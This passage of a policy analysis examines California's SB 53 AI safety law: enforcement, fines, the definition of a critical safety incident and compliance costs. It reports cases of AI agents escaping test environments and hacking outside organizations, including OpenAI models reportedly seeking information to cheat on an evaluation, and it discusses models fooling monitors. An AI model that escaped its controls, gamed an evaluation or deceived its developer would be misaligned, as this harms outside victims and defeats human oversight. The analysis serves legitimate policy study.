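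OpenAI's promise to assign every new model a tier in four categories leaves much less room for argument than the wording in the Codex dispute, because it is clear who must act, when, and what the result should look like. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have kept this promise, and the question would be whether its published summaries of risk assessments were complete enough for the act. If it never assigned them, it broke its framework. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but the Attorney General could find out by asking for the tiers.

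OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has two safety documents, which could complicate the older complaint. OpenAI might argue that the Preparedness Framework was never the one the law enforces. It would then have to identify another framework it had published by February, because the duty to have one began in January.

### What the Attorney General has done

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. These hires could help with a case like the Codex one, in which somebody has to judge whether a model is autonomous.

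There is no public sign that California Attorney General Bonta has fined or sued anyone under SB 53. He announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the start of October in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement lists his office's other work on AI, including an investigation of sexual images made with xAI's Grok and letters about chatbots and children, but no SB 53 case. He may be investigating the Midas Project's complaints confidentially, but nine months after the Codex complaint he had announced no result.

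California Attorney General Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but mainly under older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its first page the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance statute. SB 53 fit the case poorly. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack fell below the act's threshold for an incident report.

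SB 53 could still be used indirectly in the case, because a violation of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of the duty SB 53 created. If he won on that basis, it would show that a state can hold a developer to its safety policies, though the remedy would come from the older law.

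A company can't disclose a failure it doesn't know about, and the case shows how hard it can be to find out what happened inside a developer. KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut down the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the complaint, he says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says its response to his subpoenas was mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

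No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it was engaging constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But if Bonta's account is right, he struggled to get answers about an attack that the whole industry knew about. A safety test that a company quietly skipped would be harder to investigate. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to developers' full safety records, but under SB 53 he has to obtain them himself.

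### What a fine would cost

OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, as Sherwood News reported. At $20 billion a year, the company would take in SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in about 26 minutes. A developer with annual revenue just above the act's $500 million threshold would need about 17.5 hours.

The maximum penalty rises with the number of violations, but the penalty clause has no rule for counting them. Suppose a court found that OpenAI should have published four tiers for each of three releases. The court might count three violations or twelve, for a maximum of $3 million or $12 million. Even $12 million is only a little over five hours of OpenAI's revenue at the 2025 rate.

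Under SB 1047, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have owed $100 million, which is a hundred times SB 53's maximum and nearly two days of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. But SB 1047 reserved those penalties for harm or an imminent risk to public safety, so a missing risk tier probably wouldn't have qualified.

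A developer also has to consider how likely it is to pay. The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance that every step on the way to it happens. The percentages here are invented:

| | Missing section in a public report | Safeguard skipped in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone notices | 100% | 20% |
| Chance that the Attorney General then sues | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the court then finds a violation | 80% | 50% |
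| Overall chance of a fine | 24% | 3% |
| Expected fine, at the $1 million maximum | $240,000 | $30,000 |

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls the maximum penalty "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance. This is plausible for the missing section, which an employee could write in a few days for far less than $240,000.

Catching more violations is much less likely to make SB 53's fine an effective deterrent when a safeguard would delay a launch. Suppose the safeguard would hold back a product for two weeks, and the product earns $1 million a day. Skipping the safeguard would gain the company $14 million. If the company cared only about money, it would skip the safeguard even if it were certain to pay the full fine, so catching more violations wouldn't deter it.

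A larger fine wouldn't be enough by itself either. With a 3% chance of paying, a $100 million penalty has an expected cost of $3 million. The chance would have to rise above 14% before the expected cost exceeded the $14 million gain. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's larger penalties and its outside auditors, who might have raised that chance.

### Other reasons to comply

Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions another consequence of getting caught besides fines: the loss of goodwill among people who use AI. A company can lose that goodwill as soon as someone notices a breach, without a lawsuit or verdict. If exposure of the secretly skipped safeguard would cost the company $50 million in lost customers and recruits, a 20% chance of exposure makes the expected loss $10 million, over 300 times the expected fine. This is the strongest argument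 for disclosure as a deterrent, because disclosure makes exposure more likely even when the Attorney General does nothing.

Nobody knows whether $50 million is close to the true figure. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that publicity about compliance has limited effect. The Codex complaint drew national coverage in February, and the company still released three sets of system cards without the risk tiers. Customers may not care about a missing tier, although they would probably care about a missing safeguard if it led to a disaster.

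Securities law could matter more as developers sell shares to the public, because investors who lose money when a company misstates an important fact can sue for their losses. Anthropic had filed to sell shares by November 2026, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in that filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a company worth $500 billion lost 1% of its value when the truth about a misstatement came out, its shareholders would lose $5 billion, or 5,000 times SB 53's maximum fine. To recover that money, they would have to prove that the statement was false and important, and usually that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vaguely optimistic statements, so vague safety language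 protects a company here too.

Consumer-protection law has produced the most enforcement so far. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT when Bonta filed his case. Alabama is investigating whether the Hugging Face attack shows a breach of the state's consumer-protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes an Iowa-led inquiry by 15 states and a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the whole industry.

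These laws allow remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Civil penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, but 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum. A court may count a misleading claim made to thousands of customers as thousands of violations.

Private groups can also try to sue under the same law. On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits did so, asking for a court order rather than money against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. A private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, which may be difficult when the main complaint is about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

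When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with the company that contained security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. Such an agreement can require more than SB 53 does, but it binds only the company that signed it.

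SB 53 can make these other lawsuits easier to bring. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and to prove that kind of charge he needs a record of what the company said. Much of what OpenAI said was voluntary, and its lawyers could advise it to say less in future. SB 53 requires the company's framework to cover ten subjects, although the company can still choose words that are hard to prove false.

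## Checking whether the state would learn of dangerous incidents

Fines and lawsuits come after a breach, so California has to learn of a danger earlier if it is to stop it from growing. Under SB 53, the state receives confidential reports of critical safety incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the systems of outside organizations. The act probably did not require anyone to report those break-ins to the state.

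### What counts as a critical safety incident

Whether the act covered the 2026 break-ins depends on the exact wording of its four kinds of critical safety incident, which the California Legislature defined as:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means a risk on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
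3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. The use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" by one of its models, in order to subvert that developer's "controls or monitoring". This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The clauses on weights, catastrophe and loss of control all require harm to have occurred, so only the deception clause can give the state a warning before anyone is harmed.

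This also weakens the 24-hour emergency rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose a model escapes during a test, enters a hospital's network and could switch off its ventilators. Unless the model deceived its developer, this isn't a critical safety incident until a patient is hurt, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply before then. SB 53 wouldn't require the company to warn the hospital, though most companies presumably would.

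The Legislature had a broader purpose. It wrote in the act's findings that timely reports help the government respond if models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. A model can develop such a capability without injuring anyone.

News coverage at the time of signing also suggested a broader duty. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behavior by autonomous systems as examples of what companies must report. *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants*, an Agence France-Presse story in Mint, listed major cyberattacks and loss of control. Anyone who relied on these descriptions would expect the state to hear about an AI system that hacked a company. The coverage left out the condition that somebody must be hurt, and that omission is enough to explain the false reassurance without any appeal to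 psychology.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. They had also worked together through message boards without human involvement.

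Pho reported that state officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, but no court has interpreted the definition. The answers below apply the act's wording to public accounts of the attack, and a judge who could see OpenAI's records might disagree with them.

The clauses on weights and loss of control plainly don't apply, because both require death or injury. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody has reported either.

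The catastrophe clause almost certainly doesn't apply either. The attack resembles two kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But a risk of $1 billion in damage normally "materializes" when damage on that scale occurs, and no public account suggests that it did. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a fall in a company's share value wouldn't count toward the $1 billion.

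A lawyer could argue that the risk materializes as soon as the dangerous event happens, even if the damage is small by luck. On that reading, a $5 million loss from an attack that could easily have cost $2 billion would qualify. That reading seems strained, and the lawyer would still have to show that the attack on Hugging Face carried a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe.

Whether the deception clause applies is arguable. An unreleased model can trigger it, since the reporting duty covers all of a developer's frontier models and the state's form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. But every condition in the clause has to be met:

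| Condition | Reading under which OpenAI had nothing to report | Reading under which it had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the developer | Deception requires a false or concealed signal to OpenAI, such as a doctored log | Secretly escaping isolation in order to cheat on OpenAI's test is deceptive in itself |
| Subverting controls or monitoring | The models wanted a better test result, and any deception served that goal | Isolation is a control, and the models deceived OpenAI in order to get around it |
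| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | The exception covers anything that happens during a safety evaluation | The exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The attack did limited damage and doesn't show that a catastrophe is more likely | The models showed they could attack an outside company without human direction |

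KQED reads the act as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Some exception is reasonable. Researchers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, for instance by leaving a model an easy way to switch off its monitor. If the model does so, the experiment has worked. Having to report every such result would flood OES and might discourage developers from running the tests.

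But KQED's reading is probably too broad. "This behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. A test of hacking skill is designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception wouldn't apply if a model taking such a test hid from OpenAI that it had escaped.

Supporters' comments at the time of signing support the same reading. According to Mint, advocates said the act would require reports of dangerous deception "during testing", for example when a model gives false information about how well controls prevent it from helping to build bioweapons. If they described the clause correctly, it can't exempt everything that happens in a test. But a news agency's paraphrase is weak evidence of what legislators intended.

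KQED also describes a test on which the two readings would lead to different conclusions. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and report back by message. The model did so, and then built itself a route to the wider internet. The test was designed to elicit the escape, but apparently not the internet access. On the narrow reading of the exception, Anthropic might have had to report the internet access if the model had deceived the company in gaining it.

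In the Hugging Face case, the requirement of deception is a bigger obstacle than the exception, because an agent can get past a safeguard without deceiving anyone. To prove deception, an investigator would need the agents' messages and the logs that OpenAI's staff saw, which might show that an agent had disguised its activity or submitted a dishonest result. The reported plan to cheat suggests deception but doesn't prove that an agent did either. The officials' conclusion is therefore defensible, although it isn't publicly clear which condition they thought was missing.

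OpenAI had to make this judgment before any official did. A company that is unsure whether an incident meets every condition can decide that it doesn't, and outsiders will rarely know enough to object.

### Anthropic's intrusions and other cases

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had escaped their testing environments and infiltrated three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. There are no public reports of injuries or catastrophic damage, so only the deception clause could apply.

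Whether Anthropic had to report could differ for each intrusion. A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for a practice target has not deceived anyone, so Anthropic would have had nothing to report under any reading of the exception. If a model knew that its target was real and hid this from Anthropic's monitors, the case for reporting would be stronger than it was for OpenAI, but Anthropic would still have to consider whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

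Meta disclosed a similar breakout. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover these cases either, according to Mission Local, which published Pho's article. The German case is the most worrying for the state because the public learned of it only after about four months, and from a news agency, whereas Hugging Face noticed and announced its own break-in.

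A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But according to the copy of the act at AGORA, those recommendations cover only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". They don't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to consider that separately.

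### Whether anyone reported to the state

No developer appears to have said publicly that it reported any of these incidents to OES. Some may still have been reported, since companies can report incidents voluntarily and the public records law doesn't cover the reports. OES and the Attorney General can send the reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but CalMatters (2025) noted that legislators may receive them with trade secrets removed.

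The first annual summary from OES is due on 1 January 2027, but it may not show whether the state is learning of dangerous incidents. If it shows no reports, perhaps nothing reportable happened, or developers read the definition narrowly, or one of them broke the law. If it shows three, readers may be unable to tell whether the attack on Hugging Face was among them. OES could help by stating how many reports it received under each clause and how many described events that didn't qualify. It would have to be careful, because there are so few frontier developers that even those figures might identify a company.

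The reports may also contain very little. The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The act doesn't require a developer to explain the cause, supply logs or describe a fix. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

Some reports might never reach California. OES can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then follow that rule instead, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to the state. This would spare companies from reporting twice, but California would depend on federal officials to pass on warnings.

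Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to OES, so Hugging Face could have done so, though OES can choose whether to review such reports. Employees protected by the whistleblower clause can warn the Attorney General about a danger before it causes harm.

### Summaries of internal use

Developers must submit confidential summaries of risk from internal use even if no harm has occurred, so these summaries are the act's best chance of warning the state about an unreleased model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the rule, which requires a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Only staff with a specific need to know may see what the companies send.

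A three-month schedule is slow for an emergency. If a developer discovered a new danger the day after it sent a summary, OES might not read about it until the next quarter. A developer could also propose sending summaries every six months, since the act allows another "reasonable" schedule and doesn't define the word.

SB 53 also doesn't specify what a summary must contain, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out. They propose four categories of information:

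| Category | What a developer could disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; how far internal models surpass public ones in areas such as hacking; the share of internal computing they use |
| Usage | The tasks they perform; how long they work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors |
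| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; what the company will do if a model behaves in a worrying way |

Summaries could differ greatly in detail. One developer might write only that it had assessed internal use and considered the risk low, and SB 53 doesn't clearly require more than that. Another might write that its agents work for up to two days without supervision and that a model fooled the company's monitor in three of 50 trials. An official reading the second summary could ask what the model did in those three trials and whether the company had fixed the monitor.

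Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure has risks. News that a company had moved much of its computing to internal AI research could push rivals to speed up, and details of safeguards could help someone evade them. They suggest publishing only general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. SB 53's confidentiality suits this plan, provided the state receives the details. They also suggest that developers report test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, which would fix part of the timing problem.

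Their proposal is untested, so we don't yet know whether officials could use such summaries to prevent an incident. One of their examples suggests that reading alone won't be enough. David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. OES staff can't test the systems that way with a written summary.

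Neither the act nor the proposal clearly covers a model under test. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or producing training data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so they might fall outside that definition. SB 53 refers to "internal use" without defining it. OES could ask developers to include escapes during testing, but the act doesn't clearly oblige them to.

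### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

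OpenAI's first request was that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address a gap in SB 53, which starts the reporting deadline when a developer discovers an incident but sets no minimum for how hard the developer must look for one. The gap matters because developers can be slow to detect incidents, as OpenAI was in tracing the July attack to its own models.

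OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal controls. SB 53 requires developers to describe such protections but sets no standard for how well they must work. OpenAI's amendment could have added a minimum standard, depending on how legislators wrote it.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes another proposal the company had made in California. It would require developers to promptly notify an organization in writing if a model under development or evaluation bypasses the organization's security without authorization and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. SB 53 gives victims no right to such notice. The proposal would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face and, if the intrusion was material, the owner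 of the German website, even though nobody was injured.

None of these proposals, as OpenAI publicly described them, would clearly have required the company to tell the state. The developer would learn of an incident through monitoring, and the victim through a notice. Lehane supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but wrote that OpenAI was still working out which ones to include. OES could still have heard nothing unless California also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode nevertheless welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

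OpenAI made its request too late in the legislative session. *Late-Night Votes and Last-Minute Deals* (Sankus, 2026) reports that the Legislature finished its business on 1 September, eleven days after the request. There is no sign that it adopted the amendments. On 18 September, when Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) still described a high bar for reporting.

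Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report recommends that developers report more kinds of incident, and that the deadline for critical ones fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations aren't binding, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December. Covering more incidents matters more than shortening the deadline, because a 48-hour deadline would have made no difference if the act didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

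### Whether more reports would help

Defenders of a narrow definition can reply that it keeps reports few enough for officials to act on. Most mishaps in testing are harmless, and an office that receives hundreds of reports may overlook a serious one. In his complaint, Bonta counts more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, OES would receive 400 reports. If each report took a week to investigate, OES would need about eight full-time investigators, who would spend much of their time on minor failures.

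This is a good argument against requiring a report every time a model disobeys its instructions, but a weaker one for waiting until somebody is hurt. California could use a test like OpenAI's and require a report whenever a model gets past an outside organization's security and reaches confidential information. That would leave out most failures that a company contained within its own systems.

Such a rule might have produced only a handful of reports from the break-ins described above. The true number is probably higher, since the governor's announcement, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even 50 a year would be about one a week.

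*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the choices California must make early in implementing the act. It adds that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state could ask for a one-page notice of any intrusion into an outsider's systems and a full report only if the model had caused harm, concealed what it did or remained out of control. Officials could then read every notice and investigate only the worst cases.

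## Weighing compliance costs against safety gained

Reporting more incidents would mean more work for developers, and industry groups complained in 2025 that SB 53 already required too much. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Leadership Group as an opponent without giving its reasons, but the other groups explained theirs in letters.

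The cost objection combines several claims: that compliance documents and staff are expensive, that states will impose conflicting duties, that smaller competitors will suffer, and that liability will make companies less open. These claims need separate answers because a law that is cheap for OpenAI could still hurt a startup, and companies could become less honest even if compliance costs almost nothing.

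### Complaints about an earlier version

Some of the letters criticize provisions that never became law. The Chamber of Progress was responding to a version from the summer of 2025 in its letter, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reproduces. It said that developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario", which would heavily burden startups, and it objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The enacted act has no such threshold and exempts smaller developers from the framework requirement.

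The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, worried that companies would have to report trivial incidents. It gave the example of an employee who gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing (BSA, 2025). The July version of the bill would have required companies to report this. The enacted version requires a report only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.

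The Legislature gave up information about real dangers to provide this relief. The July version also required developers to report any loss of control that damaged property, and the first time a model crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds. If the attack on Hugging Face damaged Hugging Face's property, OpenAI would have had to report it under that version.

The trade groups have a better case on penalties than their phrase "possible paperwork error" suggests. The July version had several tiers of fines, with maximums ranging from $10,000 to $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). The lowest tier was for unknowing violations that put nobody in danger, such as publishing a report late, and developers would have had 30 days to fix these before paying anything, according to the California Assembly analysis from that month. The enacted act has a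 single maximum of $1 million and no grace period. The September amendments therefore cut the largest possible fine by 90% but raised the maximum for a harmless mistake a hundredfold.

A court would probably fine a company far less than $1 million for a late document, since the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. But restoring the grace period for harmless mistakes would address a fair complaint, and the public would lose very little.

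### The price of the paperwork

The trade groups put no dollar figure on developers' costs in these letters, and the Legislature's fiscal analyses cover only public spending. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Another state agency estimated an unrelated cost of $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. These figures are also out of date because they assume that the Attorney General would receive incident reports, a job that the September amendments gave to OES.

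Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the law's threshold, needs ten people to write its framework, reports and summaries, and each costs $300,000 a year. (The Department of Justice's estimate works out to $250,000 per position, including consultants.) Compliance would cost the developer $3 million a year, or 0.6% of its revenue. It would need about 83 such employees for the cost to reach 5%.

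The real cost is probably lower, because much of the work predates the law. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes the bill as requiring a handful of powerful companies to publish documents that most of them already shared, though inconsistently. Most of these companies, though not Meta, had also signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires safety frameworks and model documentation but not full publication. If seven of the ten employees would have done this work anyway, SB 53 adds $900,000 a year, or 0.18% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

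The bill's sponsors themselves told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If compliance costs almost nothing because developers already do what SB 53 requires, supporters can't also credit the law with safety tests and other safety work that those developers would have done anyway.

The industry critics' argument requires SB 53 to be both expensive and useless. But a company that writes the most minimal framework the law allows spends very little, and one that hires people to run safety tests it wasn't running gets some safety for its money. Money is wasted on work that doesn't change any decision, such as having lawyers remove every specific promise from a draft or sending the state summaries that nobody reads. Some of this surely happens, but it's hard to see how it could cost a large developer tens of millions of dollars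 a year.

Actual safety work can cost much more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's tighter security for training and testing its models required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 is cheap to comply with, but also weak, because it required OpenAI to describe its security but not to do that engineering.

BSA also argued that incident reports would take staff away from an ongoing emergency. Within 15 days, the state requires only a form with a few facts and a short statement, which the company can amend later. The objection would be serious if the state required a full investigation in that time. Deciding whether an incident qualifies is harder. BSA pointed out that the deadline runs from "discovery", which could mean the day a company first suspects an incident or the day it confirms one. The state could clarify this in a sentence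 of guidance.

### Different rules in different states

Differences between laws raise compliance costs even when a company can obey both. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, New York's RAISE Act originally gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. A developer could meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, but it would still have to check two definitions of an incident and file two reports.

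In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, worries that five or ten more states might write their own definitions. It cites a Michigan bill that would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A developer with $200 million in revenue could be subject to all of Michigan's requirements but too small for most of California's.

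The cost of compliance depends on how much states copy from each other. If ten states each required separate work costing $3 million a year, a developer at California's revenue threshold would spend $30 million, or 6% of its annual revenue. If nine of them mostly copied California and each law required the developer to add one employee, it would spend $5.7 million, or about 1.1%.

New York has moved toward California's approach. Its amended act now uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some differences remain, such as the penalty for a repeat violation, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) puts at up to $3 million in New York, while California's maximum stays at $1 million. Two states are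 too few to show what the rest will do, but so far SB 53 has served more as a model for other states than as the first of many conflicting state laws.

In August 2025 OpenAI's Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have saved some duplicate work, but Californians could have lost the public documents that are the main point of a transparency law. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher quoted in Transformer, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

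### Smaller companies and the "moat"

Fixed costs are harder on small companies than on large ones. SB 53 deals with this by exempting developers below its revenue threshold from the expensive duties. One employee could do most of the remaining work alongside another job. A startup that builds an app on another company's model and trains no frontier model has no duties under the law.

CalChamber and its partners objected to this exemption for smaller developers and wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. That makes sense as safety policy, but it conflicts with their complaint about costs. Someone would have to test a small company's model to find out whether it is dangerous, and the company would probably have to pay for the tests.

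They also quoted the California Report's warning that a revenue threshold can cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Suppose a retailer with $50 billion in sales trains one frontier model for its own use. It would have to write a full framework, while a specialist AI company with $400 million in revenue and a more capable model would not. The retailer could easily afford to comply, so the specialist's exemption is the greater problem.

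In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, including monitoring of models during training. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, then said such rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. His work means he knows the market but may also have a commercial interest in it. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025 while arguing for fewer state requirements, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

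The moat argument is much stronger against the rules OpenAI requested than against SB 53 as it stands. Suppose the monitoring cost $50 million a year, another invented figure:

| Annual revenue | SB 53 paperwork at $3 million | Monitoring at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.6% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 0.06% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.015% | 0.25% |

A cost of 10% of revenue could keep a company from competing at the frontier. But this would affect only developers near the threshold, unless California extended the rules to smaller ones. OpenAI's main rivals, such as Google and Anthropic, could afford the monitoring. Kimura's warning about small upstarts assumes the rules would eventually cover more companies.

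OpenAI's motives are hard to judge from its behavior. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, though it might have supported the bill if it had seen safety law mainly as protection from competitors. But by August 2026 it was already paying to strengthen its safeguards, so a legal requirement would have cost it less than it would have cost rivals that hadn't started. It had also just suffered an embarrassing security failure and had good reason to look responsible. Kimura himself thinks the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary. A legislator could accept the useful parts of the request and keep the exemption for small developers without deciding what OpenAI wanted.

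### Whether liability makes companies say less

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers interviews and blog posts as well as official reports. Some observers fear that this encourages silence. Suppose an interviewer asks a developer's head of safety whether the company's next model could help someone make a biological weapon. If she says "probably not" and the company's tests suggest otherwise, the company may have broken the law. Declining to comment almost certainly wouldn't break it, so a cautious lawyer would tell her to do that.

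The trade groups wanted the ban to cover only intentional falsehoods, or at least only intentional and reckless ones. Wiener instead added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive who sincerely tells reporters that a model is safe, without having looked at the test results, would not violate a rule limited to intentional lies. But his sincerity is not enough for Wiener's exemption, because the statement also has to be reasonable.

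California's version is better for preventing false reassurance, because it gives executives a reason to check before they reassure anyone. Silence is also better than a baseless claim that everything is under control. But the law does harm when it discourages an honest warning. The exemption should protect a mistaken warning if the speaker had a reasonable basis for it, though the company might still have to pay lawyers to prove that.

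The law limits how little a company can say about risk. A large developer can cancel a podcast appearance, but it still has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model. Developers also kept talking publicly about the dangers during 2026, as Amodei's essay and OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra show. They might have said more without the law, but any chilling effect isn't strong enough to be obvious.

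CalChamber's coalition made a related argument in July 2025, that a developer shouldn't have to keep using a safeguard just because it had published it, if a better one became available. SB 53 lets the developer switch if it updates its framework, and any required explanation should be easy to write if the new safeguard is better.

The coalition also compared publishing detailed descriptions of cybersecurity to a bank posting its security camera locations online. Developers can redact such details, but the Chamber of Progress complained that even explaining a redaction might reveal something sensitive. An attacker seems unlikely to learn much from an explanation such as "we removed two paragraphs about server access to protect cybersecurity".

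### What the money buys

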